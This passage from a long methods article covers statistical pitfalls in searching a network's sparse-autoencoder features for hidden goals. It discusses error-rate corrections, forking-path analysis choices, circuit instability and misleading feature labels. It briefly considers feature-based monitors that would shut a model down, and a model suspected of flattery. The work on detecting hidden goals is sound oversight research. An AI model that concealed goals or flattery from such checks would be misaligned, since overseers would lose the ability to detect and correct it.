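| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.0440 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 | 0.0119 |
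| 8 | 0.2100 | 0.0167 | 0.0400 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.4800 | 0.0250 | 0.0450 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.8300 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0171 |
| **Findings** | | **3** | **5** | **2** |

Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the fourth-smallest p-value is above its own threshold but still counts as a finding, because the fifth-smallest meets its threshold and the procedure also reports every candidate with a smaller p-value. Whether a candidate is reported can therefore depend on other candidates' p-values, which can't happen under Bonferroni.

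A false discovery rate applies to a whole list and doesn't carry over to a part of it. Suppose a researcher reports 100 features at $q = 0.1$ and then keeps the five that look like goals. About ten of the 100 may be false, and all five could be among them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, chose Holm over Benjamini-Hochberg for a similar reason. They tested 24,576 features of GPT-2 small and wanted stronger protection for each one because they planned to compare every significant feature with its published description.

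### Allowing a fixed number of false findings

Carlson's method sits between these two kinds of guarantee. It is meant for economists who have free-text survey answers and want to find out how two groups differ without naming the differences in advance. The same method could compare a model's transcripts before and after a stage of training. It works as follows:

1. Run each text through a language model with an SAE, and record for every feature a 1 if it is active anywhere in the text and a 0 if not.
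2. For every feature, compute a test statistic, such as the difference between the groups in how often the feature is active.
3. Choose a small number $k$, and set the cutoff so that the probability of $k$ or more false findings is at most α.

The *k-FWER* is the probability of making at least $k$ false discoveries, and with $k = 1$ it is the family-wise error rate. To find the cutoff that holds it at about 5%, the researcher subtracts each feature's average, multiplies each text's row of values by its own random number, recomputes all the statistics and records the $k$-th largest. After thousands of repeats, the cutoff is the value that the $k$-th largest exceeded 5% of the time. Because every value in a row is multiplied by the same number, the simulation preserves the correlations between features, so the cutoff doesn't have to guard against the worst possible dependence.

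Carlson applied the method to 1,033 answers from an experiment about a person who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Some participants saw a version that gave the person "social cover" with an evidence-based article. Of 12,005 features, two differed significantly between the groups at $k = 1$, and both concerned articles. At $k = 5$, 11 differed significantly, including one that the labelling model described as mentions of a prestigious author or institution. The probability that five or more of the 11 are false is below 5%, so up to four could be false without breaking the guarantee.

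The simulation had no advantage over simpler methods at $k = 1$. A Bonferroni correction for 12,005 features would require a test statistic of about 4.6, and only the same two features exceed it, at 5.02 and 4.80.

The guarantee is also asymptotic: it holds in the limit as the number of texts grows. The theorem requires a quantity at least as large as $k^8\log^5(pn)/n$ to shrink towards zero, where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of texts. For Carlson's data this quantity is above 1,000 even with $k = 1$. Such conditions are often much stricter than necessary, so the 11 findings may well be sound, but the theorem doesn't show that the guarantee holds for a sample of this size.

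### Fake features as a comparison

*Model-X knockoffs* do without p-values. Every feature competes with a fake version of itself:

1. For each feature, generate a fake, called a knockoff, without using the outcome. The fakes must be related to one another and to the real features in the same way as the real features are, so that swapping any feature with its fake leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
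2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the real and fake features together.
3. For each feature $j$, compute $W_j$, the size of the real feature's weight minus the size of its fake's weight.
4. For any margin $t$, let $B(t)$ be the number of features that beat their fakes by $t$ or more, and $L(t)$ the number that lose by $t$ or more. Report the features with $W_j \ge \tau$, where τ is the smallest $t$ above zero that gives

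$$\frac{1+L(t)}{B(t)}\le q$$

An unrelated feature is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it, so the number of features that lose by $t$ or more estimates how many unrelated ones win by $t$ or more. *Knockoff+* adds 1 to this count, which guarantees that the false discovery rate is at most $q$ for any sample size and any dependence between features. But the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the features to make proper fakes.

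A feature counts as "unrelated" to the outcome here if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features already give. A feature that exactly duplicates another can therefore track the outcome perfectly and still count as unrelated.

Enkhbayar found the 129 sentiment features mentioned earlier by running knockoff+ at $q = 0.1$ on features from the model's layer 3, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Estimating how features vary together requires more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. He drew the fakes from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real features, and fitted a logistic regression that pushes weak weights to zero. He concluded that about 25% of highly active features carry information about sentiment, and that the rest are noise or spurious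 correlations.

Since 129 features outscored their knockoffs by at least τ = 0.158, the knockoff+ formula implies that at most 11 were outscored by theirs by that much. An imbalance this large means that either many of the 129 features carry sentiment or the knockoffs were systematically weak controls.

The fakes may have been weak because they were drawn from a normal distribution. Enkhbayar writes that the method assumes nothing about normality, but the guarantee depends on the fakes matching the real features, and SAE activations are never negative and mostly zero. The feature with the third-highest $W$ was active on 5.2% of inputs. A normal fake is almost never exactly zero, and if its average is near zero, it is negative about half the time. The fakes reproduce the real features' averages and covariances but no other relation between them. Suppose a feature is active only when some true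 sentiment feature is very strongly active, and adds no information about sentiment beyond that feature. Its fake loses this pattern, so the real feature may regularly beat its fake even though it should not be selected. Enkhbayar could have checked for this by generating artificial labels from a known subset of the features and counting how many others the method selected.

Filtering features by activation didn't use the sentiment labels, so it doesn't create false findings by itself, but it discarded 32,256 features before any test. Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may miss rare but important ones. This could be serious for a goal search, since a goal that matters only in unusual situations may have a feature that rarely activates. The filter also changes what the findings mean, because a feature that would have been redundant alongside a discarded one now counts as real.

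To check its result, the paper reports that a classifier reached 77.4% accuracy on the sentences it was trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. In one place the paper says this classifier used only the 129 selected features, and in another that it used all 512 features and their fakes. The difference matters because a classifier with many inputs can fit random labels. Trained on 4,096 random labels, an ordinary linear classifier would get about 72% of them right with 1,024 noise inputs and about 57% with 129. Enkhbayar's classifier penalises large weights, which would lower both numbers somewhat. If the 77.4% came from the larger classifier, it is weak evidence that the features carry any signal.

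Enkhbayar also reports that the selected features' average $W$ was 5.40 times the average absolute value of the rejected features' $W$. Taking the top quarter of any set of numbers produces such a gap, and even for pure normal noise the ratio is about 2.

The test doesn't show that 75% of the features are noise. A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak, because there were too few sentences, or because another feature carries the same information. Of the 383 unselected features, 203 scored higher than their fakes, but by less than the threshold. That is close to the half expected from noise, but a couple of dozen of the 203 could be weak sentiment features.

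The method also doesn't support the statement that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which the paper gives as an example of what researchers could report. The 10% is an average over imagined repetitions of the whole study, so the false share in any one list can be higher.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An *e-value* is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the amount a gambler ends up with after starting with 1 unit and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ending with $1/\alpha$ units or more is at most α. An e-value of 20 therefore plays the same role as p = 0.05.

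The gambler can also bet repeatedly as data arrive. The running total is an *e-process*, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is still at most α, so the researcher may check it after every observation and stop at any time. Checking an ordinary p-value this way, and stopping once it falls below 0.05, would produce a false-positive rate far above 5%.

For many candidates, the *e-BH* procedure works like Benjamini-Hochberg:

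1. Sort the $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, $e_{(1)}, \dots, e_{(K)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $e_{(k)} \ge K/(\alpha k)$.
3. Report the $k$ candidates with the largest e-values.

The false discovery rate is at most $\alpha$, however the e-values depend on one another. If the procedure reports $k$ candidates, each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha k)$, so its share of the list, $1/k$, is at most $\alpha/K$ times its e-value. An unrelated candidate's e-value averages at most 1, so it adds at most $\alpha/K$ to the expected share of false discoveries. There are at most $K$ unrelated candidates, so the total is at most $\alpha$.

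In the 2026 workshop poster *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera builds an e-process for each feature from paired ablations, which compare the model's behaviour with and without the feature. On synthetic data with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in 10 runs at a target of 5%, and found features in proportion to their effect size. On GPT-2 small, Khera tested 89 candidate features on *indirect object identification*, the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Six features passed at 0.05, which required each to have an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Knockoffs with a normal distribution found none on the same data.

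A simplified bet shows how much data it takes to reach such numbers. On each prompt, the gambler bets half the current total that ablating the feature will make the model's answer worse, so the total grows by half after a win and halves after a loss. If ablation makes the answer worse on 80% of prompts, a total that starts at 1 reaches 297 after about 31 prompts on average.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies a related sequential method to claims that a circuit, a set of connected components, accounts for a model's behaviour. The method gives confidence intervals that stay valid however long testing continues. A version that adapts to the noise in the results was 10 to 30 times more efficient.

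### When there is only one goal to find

Khera's comparison makes knockoffs look much weaker than e-values, but the knockoff+ formula alone may explain the difference. The numerator of the formula's ratio is at least 1, so the ratio can't be $q$ or less unless at least $1/q$ features pass. If the procedure returns anything, it therefore returns at least 10 findings at $q = 0.1$ and at least 20 at $q = 0.05$. If Khera used knockoff+ at 0.05, it could not have returned only the six features, even with perfect fakes. It would have needed at least 20 of the 89 candidates to beat their fakes by some margin, with no feature losing by that much.

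This doesn't prove that the floor caused the zero. Knockoffs test whether a feature's activation carries information about the outcome, while ablation tests whether removing the feature changes the outcome, so more than six features could have been real in the knockoff sense. The Gaussian knockoffs may also have matched the real activations poorly. Rerunning the knockoffs at $q = 0.2$, where the floor is five, would help separate these explanations. Dropping the 1 from the numerator removes the floor, but also the guarantee that the false discovery rate stays below $q$.

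A mouse whose only goal is the corner may have just one goal feature in its whole dictionary. The table shows what a single standout candidate needs to pass at the 0.05 level when no other candidate is strong enough to help it pass.

| Procedure | 89 candidates | 32,768 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg | p ≤ 0.00056 | p ≤ 0.0000015 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | p ≤ 0.00011 | p ≤ 0.00000014 |
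| e-BH | e ≥ 1,780 | e ≥ 655,360 |
| Knockoff+ | cannot report it | cannot report it |

When a researcher expects only one true finding, Benjamini-Hochberg has no advantage over Bonferroni, because its thresholds loosen only when there are other findings. Carlson's method has to go back to $k = 1$, since a guarantee that allows four false findings is too weak to be useful. Knockoff+ can report a lone feature only at $q = 1$, which permits every finding to be false. It is better suited to questions like Enkhbayar's, where dozens of features may carry sentiment.

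Large e-values can be reached with fairly few prompts because the total grows by multiplication. In the simplified bet, reaching 1,780 takes about 40 prompts and reaching 655,360 takes about 72, so testing 368 times as many candidates less than doubles the number of prompts per candidate. Most of the computation comes from running the ablations for every feature, which takes about 2.4 million runs at 72 prompts per feature. Detecting a weak effect would take many more.

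A researcher who suspects certain features can also divide α unevenly before looking at the data. If she reserves half of 0.05 for ten suspected features and half for the other 32,758, each suspected feature needs p ≤ 0.0025 and each of the others needs p ≤ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, approximately. Bonferroni's argument still applies because the thresholds add up to 0.05. Compared with an even split, the threshold is over a thousand times looser for the suspected features and about half as large for the rest, which she can still search open-endedly.

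### True associations with false interpretations

All these procedures limit how often a researcher reports a relation that isn't there, but a real relation may still be the wrong kind for the claim, such as a correlation offered as evidence of a cause. Suppose a network has two internal numbers that are always equal, and its output copies the second. The first number correlates perfectly with the output, so it would pass any correction given enough data, but changing it doesn't affect the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this example and proves a general version. Activations recorded on ordinary prompts show how the output varies along the combinations that occur in those prompts. If an intervention pushes the activations in a direction that never occurs there, the recorded data are compatible with an effect of any size,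 positive or negative.

Guo and colleagues tested features that had passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction in four pairs of language models and SAEs. They fitted a line to predict the model's output from each feature's activation, and compared its slope with the effect of slightly increasing the feature inside the model. The median effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the slope. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) took the 150 features most strongly associated with a concept in each of four Pythia setups. On separate data, the strength of a feature's association imperfectly predicted whether ablating it affected that concept in particular.

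Researchers can apply a correction to ablation results instead of correlations. Khera does this with e-values, and *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does it with Benjamini-Hochberg for features that respond to a single vocabulary item. Each finding is then a feature whose removal changes the model's behaviour, which rules out cases like the idle first number. The "wall ahead" feature would still pass, since the mouse needs it to navigate.

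Corrections also don't test whether a feature's label is accurate. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences of the John-and-Mary type and compared its features on the 61 failures with those on the 239 successes. After Holm's correction, 146 features remained significant. The strongest was active in 42 of the failures and only 3 of the successes. An automatic grader gave its published label, "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", an average score of 96 out of 100. A reader could easily conclude that a cryptography feature was interfering with the task.

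None of the sentences was about encryption, but in 45 of them the object changing hands was "the keys", and the feature barely activated on the rest. The model failed 93.3% of the sentences with keys and 7.5% of the others, so any feature that responded to the word would correlate with failure. Ablating the feature didn't restore the right answers. Because the sentences used only eight different object phrases, the evidence for a general claim about what causes failure is closer to one unusual object out of eight than to 300 separate sentences. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five random seeds, the model failed on at least 75% of the keys sentences every time, but this feature ranked first in only one of the five runs. In the main run, the next nine features had almost the same effect size.

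## Analysis choices made along the way

Every correction so far depends on the number of tests, and a researcher may honestly count only one. Suppose she picks a feature in advance, then records its activation and the mouse's destination in 200 small mazes and 200 large ones. She plots the results and sees a pattern only in the large mazes, which makes sense to her because a goal of reaching the corner should matter most when the corner is far away. She runs one test, on the large mazes, and gets p = 0.04. If the pattern had appeared only in the small mazes, she could have reasoned that long routes add noise and tested the small mazes instead.

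If the feature is unrelated to the corner, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one of the two sets would reach significance at the 0.05 level. Because she tests whichever set looks stronger, her single test has the same false-positive rate. If she also split the mazes by three other properties, she would have 16 groups, and testing only the most striking one would give a false positive 56% of the time.

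### One test, chosen after a look at the data

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, named this problem after a story by Borges. At each step the researcher makes a reasonable choice given the data, but different data would have led her to a different reasonable choice. They distinguish four ways of testing data $y$, where $\varphi$ stands for all the choices about groups, exclusions and measures:

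- **A unique test.** The researcher computes $T(y)$, the only test available.
- **A test fixed in advance.** She chooses $\varphi$ before seeing the data and computes $T(y;\varphi)$.
- **A test that depends on the data.** She computes one test, $T(y;\varphi(y))$, but would have computed another if the data had been different.
- **Fishing.** She computes $J$ tests and reports the best.

A researcher who fishes by running $J$ tests can correct for $J$. If she runs only one test but chooses it based on the data, she has no such count to correct for. Her analysis choices $\varphi(y)$ would change with the data $y$ if the study were repeated, so to correct her p-value she would need to know what she would have done with every dataset she might have seen. Gelman (2018) calls this "multiple potential testing" in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*.

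Gelman and Loken illustrate the problem with two 2013 studies, published in the same psychology journal, of how women's behaviour changes with their menstrual cycle. One team compared days 6–14 with all other days and found that women wore red or pink more often. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, dropped the remaining days, and found opposite effects on the politics of single and married women. Each team could say that its choices followed from its theory, but neither had fixed them publicly in advance. Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value already depends on what other data would have shown, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about how the researchers would have analysed other data. They concede that criticising researchers on this basis may seem unfair.

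The choices open to a researcher are also called *researcher degrees of freedom*. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly raises the false-positive rate. In many cases, a researcher is more likely to find false evidence of an effect than to correctly find no evidence of one. They ran computer simulations and two experiments, in one of which they deliberately supported the impossible hypothesis that a treatment makes people younger. Gelman and Loken came to regret the term, because researchers who know they ran only one analysis may conclude that the problem doesn't affect them.

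### Forks in a search for a goal

A search for a goal involves many such choices. The table uses invented examples to show how each one could look obvious to a careful researcher once she has seen some results.

| Choice | What the researcher sees | What then seems sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The corner signal is faint in layer 6 and clear in layer 9 | Report layer 9, because goals probably form late |
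| Dictionary | A large SAE spreads the signal over several features | Use a smaller SAE |
| Prompts or mazes | The signal disappears in very small mazes | Leave them out, because the corner is always close |
| Metric | The feature predicts the mouse's first turn but not its destination | Score the first turn |
| Ablation type | Setting the feature to zero stops the mouse moving | Switch to resampling, which keeps activations realistic |
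| Steering strength | Strength 5 does nothing and strength 50 breaks the mouse | Report strength 20 |
| Threshold | No feature passes the corrected threshold, but three come close | Call the search exploratory and loosen the threshold |
| Stopping point | p = 0.06 after 200 mazes | Run 100 more |

Mini and colleagues, for instance, tuned the strength of their steering by hand in the maze network.

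If each of the eight choices has three reasonable options, there are 6,561 possible analyses, and the researcher may run only one. Applying a Bonferroni correction for 6,561 tests would be a poor remedy, because many of the analyses would give nearly the same answer and the figure of three options per choice is arbitrary.

Gelman and Loken say that forking paths would matter much less with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. Running the network on more inputs helps with choices such as which mazes to leave out, where the danger is mistaking noise for a pattern. It helps less with the choice of ablation type or metric, because those choices change what the researcher measures. Even with unlimited data, she could get precise answers from each analysis that still differ from one another.

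### How much the answer can change

A researcher can find out how much such choices matter by running every combination. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) does this for *circuit discovery*, in which a program looks for the part of a network that accounts for a behaviour. Because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation if they used the same tool on the same model with different defensible settings.

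The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification, the John-and-Mary task. A circuit here is a set of *edges*, drawn from the 32,491 connections between the model's components. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation, and planned 18,480 combinations, or *specifications*. One of the seven scoring methods crashed because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix it because the library was part of what the study was testing, so 15,840 specifications remained.

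A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour mainly happens (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 specifications, so only 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common was "early layers, distributed" (41.1%), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). For the median pair of circuits, 4% of the edges found in either circuit were in both.

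The table shows how often two statements still disagree when both analysts make the same choice on one of the seven points.

| Choice | Options planned | Disagreement left if both analysts choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging circuits | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation type | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method of scoring edges | 7 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to make the altered prompts used for ablation | 4 | 70.9% |
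| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the seed hardly helps, so most of the disagreement comes from the analysts' methods and not from the luck of the sample.

The headline figures come from one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. The threshold rule discarded 52.3% of specifications. It kept almost every specification that used the comprehensiveness metric but only 22% of those that used sufficiency. As a result, about half of the surviving statements came from comprehensiveness, although Mahale had planned for a quarter.

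The choice of circuit size matters most. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more gave the same statement. About 18% of all pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one, and such a pair can't overlap by more than 0.1%. Much of the disagreement, and some of the low overlap, therefore comes from comparing small circuits with nearly a third of the network.

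When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.5%. Equally sized random sets of edges disagreed 42.3% of the time, so the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones. The 27.5% is an average of very different rates. Pairs of 10-edge circuits disagreed 45% of the time and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits never did, and these two sizes make up almost nine-tenths of the equal-size pairs. The 45% figure is more relevant to a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand.

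### Different circuits for the same computation

Changing the data can also change the circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) resampled a task's examples 100 times and ran the same discovery method on each version. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The average was 79% for circuits found on freshly generated datasets for the same task. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 80%.

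Changing the settings had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of a method produced circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the same task, with only three edges in common. But some of these circuits explained little. On the John-and-Mary task, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. If two explanations both fail, their differences don't show that the model has two mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues also warn that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, because some of the instability may come from small samples or from approximations in the method.

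In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using three samples for each condition. Within a model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% to 76% on average.

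If the circuits performed different computations, the edges found only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions worked almost as well as a full circuit. When the researchers replaced these models' internal activations for one band with those for another, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

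These tests might be unable to detect a difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first word. In all six networks that demonstrably used separate components for the two rules, the tests detected the difference, and edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a difference in a constructed example, but they might miss others in an ordinary model, and they would miss a difference in how the model uses the same edge at different positions in the text.

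Mahale disputes that the circuits in the GPT-2 grid are versions of one mechanism, arguing that interchangeable circuits would succeed on the same examples. Two of the circuits both succeeded or both failed on 60% of examples, but almost all of that agreement came from their similar overall accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits got about 51% of examples right, which amounts to guessing if the test was a choice between two names. Circuits that guess will often disagree even if they don't differ in any other way. The per-example evidence on the other side is also weak. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. But those circuits were typically right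 88% to 96% of the time, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated.

The transfer and replacement tests are therefore the better evidence, and they favour a single mechanism. But the circuits tested came mainly from one method and performed the task fairly well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a method from the gradient-based family that Mahale relied on, circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the larger models. Both papers could be right if good circuits are interchangeable but many defensible settings don't produce them. Running the transfer tests on the accurate circuits in Mahale's grid would help settle the question.

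Either way, a claim that a particular circuit is the model's goal would be doubtful. If many circuits carry out the same computation, that circuit is only one of several equally good candidates. If not, the finding depends on the analysis settings. None of the three studies searched for a goal, though. Each started with a task that researchers had already chosen. An open-ended search also requires deciding which behaviour needs explaining, which adds more analysis choices.

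### Reporting every defensible analysis

A *multiverse analysis* runs all the defensible versions of an analysis and reports all the results. Mahale's grid follows this approach, which Steegen and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016. A specification curve is a chart that ranks the results and shows which choices led to each. A team that thinks it has found a corner feature could report how many of the 6,561 analyses the feature passes and which choices make it fail.

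Even a small multiverse can be useful. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated one comparison with three types of ablation. With resampling, edges found for a frequency band helped that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, a significant difference in all five models. With zero ablation the advantage almost disappeared, and with mean ablation it was not significant in any model. A team that had used only resampling could have reported that the edges were specialised. For a second task, subject–verb agreement, they caution that an effect was significant under one type of ablation but not the others, while the difference between the types was not itself significant.

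Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when to rely on a claim. At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement must appear in at least 80% of the specifications. In the GPT-2 grid it appeared in 41.1%, which is below that threshold.

The share of analyses that support a claim isn't the probability that the claim is true. Adding a near-copy of one option to the grid would change the share without adding any evidence, and including poor methods can make a sound finding look fragile. A finding can also hold in every analysis because they all have the same flaw. In the study where GPT-2 small failed on sentences about keys, a researcher could try every layer, metric and threshold on the same 300 sentences and keep finding features that seem to explain the failures. Only testing different sentences would reveal the problem.

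### Preregistering a search without a hypothesis

*Preregistration* means fixing the plan for collecting and analysing data in a dated public record before the work begins. In Gelman and Loken's notation, it replaces $\varphi(y)$ with $\varphi$. They think they could hardly preregister most of their own research, because they often study public data they already know and think of their best hypotheses only after looking at the data. They find preregistration more sensible where new data are easy to get. This is usually the case with a neural network.

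A strict plan can also make people miss things. One statistician, commenting on Gelman's post, described a study of tumours in which the results depended strongly on the day of the biopsy. The lab processed Friday's samples on Monday, and the extra time in the freezer affected them. Nobody would have preregistered a test for the day of the biopsy. Gelman would rather researchers present all relevant comparisons, ideally in a multilevel model, than run one preregistered test.

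A researcher who doesn't know what goal she is looking for can't preregister a hypothesis about it, but she can preregister three other things:

- **The search procedure.** She lists the layers, dictionaries, prompts and candidates, and says how she will rank them. She also writes down her rules for foreseeable problems, for example that she will switch from zero ablation to resampling if the mouse stops moving in more than 10% of mazes.
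- **The stopping rule.** She sets the number of runs, or uses an e-process, which lets her stop at any time.
- **The test.** She specifies the metric, the null hypothesis, the threshold, the correction and what she will count as a failure.

If these rules are complete enough for a computer to follow, she can also estimate the false-positive rate without counting forking paths. She shuffles the mouse's destinations among the mazes, runs the whole procedure, including every switch between methods, and records whether it reports a finding. After 1,000 shuffles, she knows roughly how often it reports one when the features and destinations are unrelated.

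The goal's name still comes from the search. Once the researcher has a name, she can write a second plan that predicts what the feature will do, then test that prediction on data the search did not use.

Disclosure is a weaker safeguard, which *False-Positive Psychology* recommends through six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers. It takes little effort, but researchers can disclose only the choices they made, and the problem of forking paths also includes the choices they would have made if the data had been different.

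Mahale's study shows both the value of a preregistered plan and its limits. Mahale recorded the plan before the main run, drafted two abstracts so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise, and logged every deviation. In one planned comparison, random circuits looked more stable than the whole grid, with 67.7% disagreement against 73.2%. Only a breakdown by circuit size showed that the mixture of sizes had reversed the result. Mahale also planned to test whether the statements disagreed more than the circuits' answers did. The statements disagreed more overall, by 33 percentage points, but the difference reached the required 10 points at only four of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reported the breakdowns alongside the planned results.

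## How expectation shapes the reading of a feature

Even if a researcher fixes every step of a search in advance, she still has to interpret the feature it returns. She usually has some idea of what might be wrong with the model. If she suspects flattery, a feature that is active on friendly messages will look like a flattery feature to her.

### How a feature gets its name

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI described how a language model can name the features in a large dictionary. The procedure works roughly like this:

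1. Run a large collection of texts through the model, and record where the feature is active and how strongly.
2. Choose some of these texts as examples, and mark the words on which the feature is active.
3. Show the examples to a language model and ask it to describe what they have in common. This description is the feature's *label*.
4. Score the label. Give a language model the label and a mixture of other texts, and ask which of them activate the feature.

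In one of EleutherAI's examples, the marked words were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so "idioms" would be a sensible label. EleutherAI estimated that processing 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A wrong label can still score well. Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't", and its label is "the word stop". EleutherAI's test uses 50 texts that activate the feature and 20 random texts that don't. The label fits all 50. If one ordinary text in 200 contains "stop" in some other context, there is a 90% chance that none of the 20 random texts does, in which case the test can't show that the label is too broad. EleutherAI acknowledges that its scores favour labels that are too broad. It also used the same model, Llama 3 70B, for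 most of the labelling and scoring, so an association that led the model to write a bad label could also lead it to score that label well.

EleutherAI tried a harder test, in which the scoring model had to determine whether the right words were marked in each text. The model failed to recognise the texts with the wrong words marked, perhaps because the task was too difficult.

Some features cannot be sensibly described by the texts that activate them. One feature in a Pythia model was active on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks. The labelling model found a pattern only when it was also given the words that the feature made the model more likely to write next, such as "she", "her" and "herself". In a search for goals, a feature that carries a goal might likewise be easier to recognise by what it makes the model do than by the texts that activate it.

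### Naming a feature after its strongest examples

Researchers often label a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, because these usually have the clearest pattern. EleutherAI found that such labels were too narrow and scored worse than labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths.

The 2024 forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* criticizes the name of Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, comparing it to calling water "the drowning liquid". The feature does correspond to the bridge at very high activations, but the post estimates that these are under 10% of its activations, based on a rough reading by eye of a graph that Anthropic published. The bridge is irrelevant to a typical text on which the feature is active.

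The post similarly says that a "code error" feature is active on many things that aren't code errors. A developer who shut the model down whenever the feature was active would get too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would let some real errors through. But the post doesn't measure how often either happens. One commenter replied that strong activations matter more, because removing weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. The commenter also pointed out that when Anthropic ablated the feature, the model predicted the output of faulty code as if it had no error. So the label may describe what the feature does when strongly active, but a monitor would have to deal with the weak activations too.

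### Finding patterns in random directions

A label based on one collection of texts may not fit another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the meaning of single neurons in BERT's last layer. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active for sentences asking about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. On novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have had a clear but misleading label.

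To check how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They didn't know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two people read each set.

| What the set contained | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
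| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, which Bolukbasi and colleagues explain partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction are often near one another and share a topic, whether or not the direction is meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions that were meaningful across all four of their datasets, but these are hard to identify from the top ten sentences.

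The bottom row also shows how easily people see patterns. On average, a single reader found a pattern in about a third of the sets of random sentences. The readers were the researchers themselves, and their counts varied widely. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Researchers train SAE features to be active on few inputs, so these features should be more meaningful than random directions in BERT. But a small or unusual dataset can still mislead whoever names them, as happened with the "cryptographic keys" feature.

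### The texts where the feature stays silent

Lists of activating examples don't include similar texts on which the feature was inactive. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features are inactive on similar texts. For each feature, they showed 15 activating examples to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it is active.

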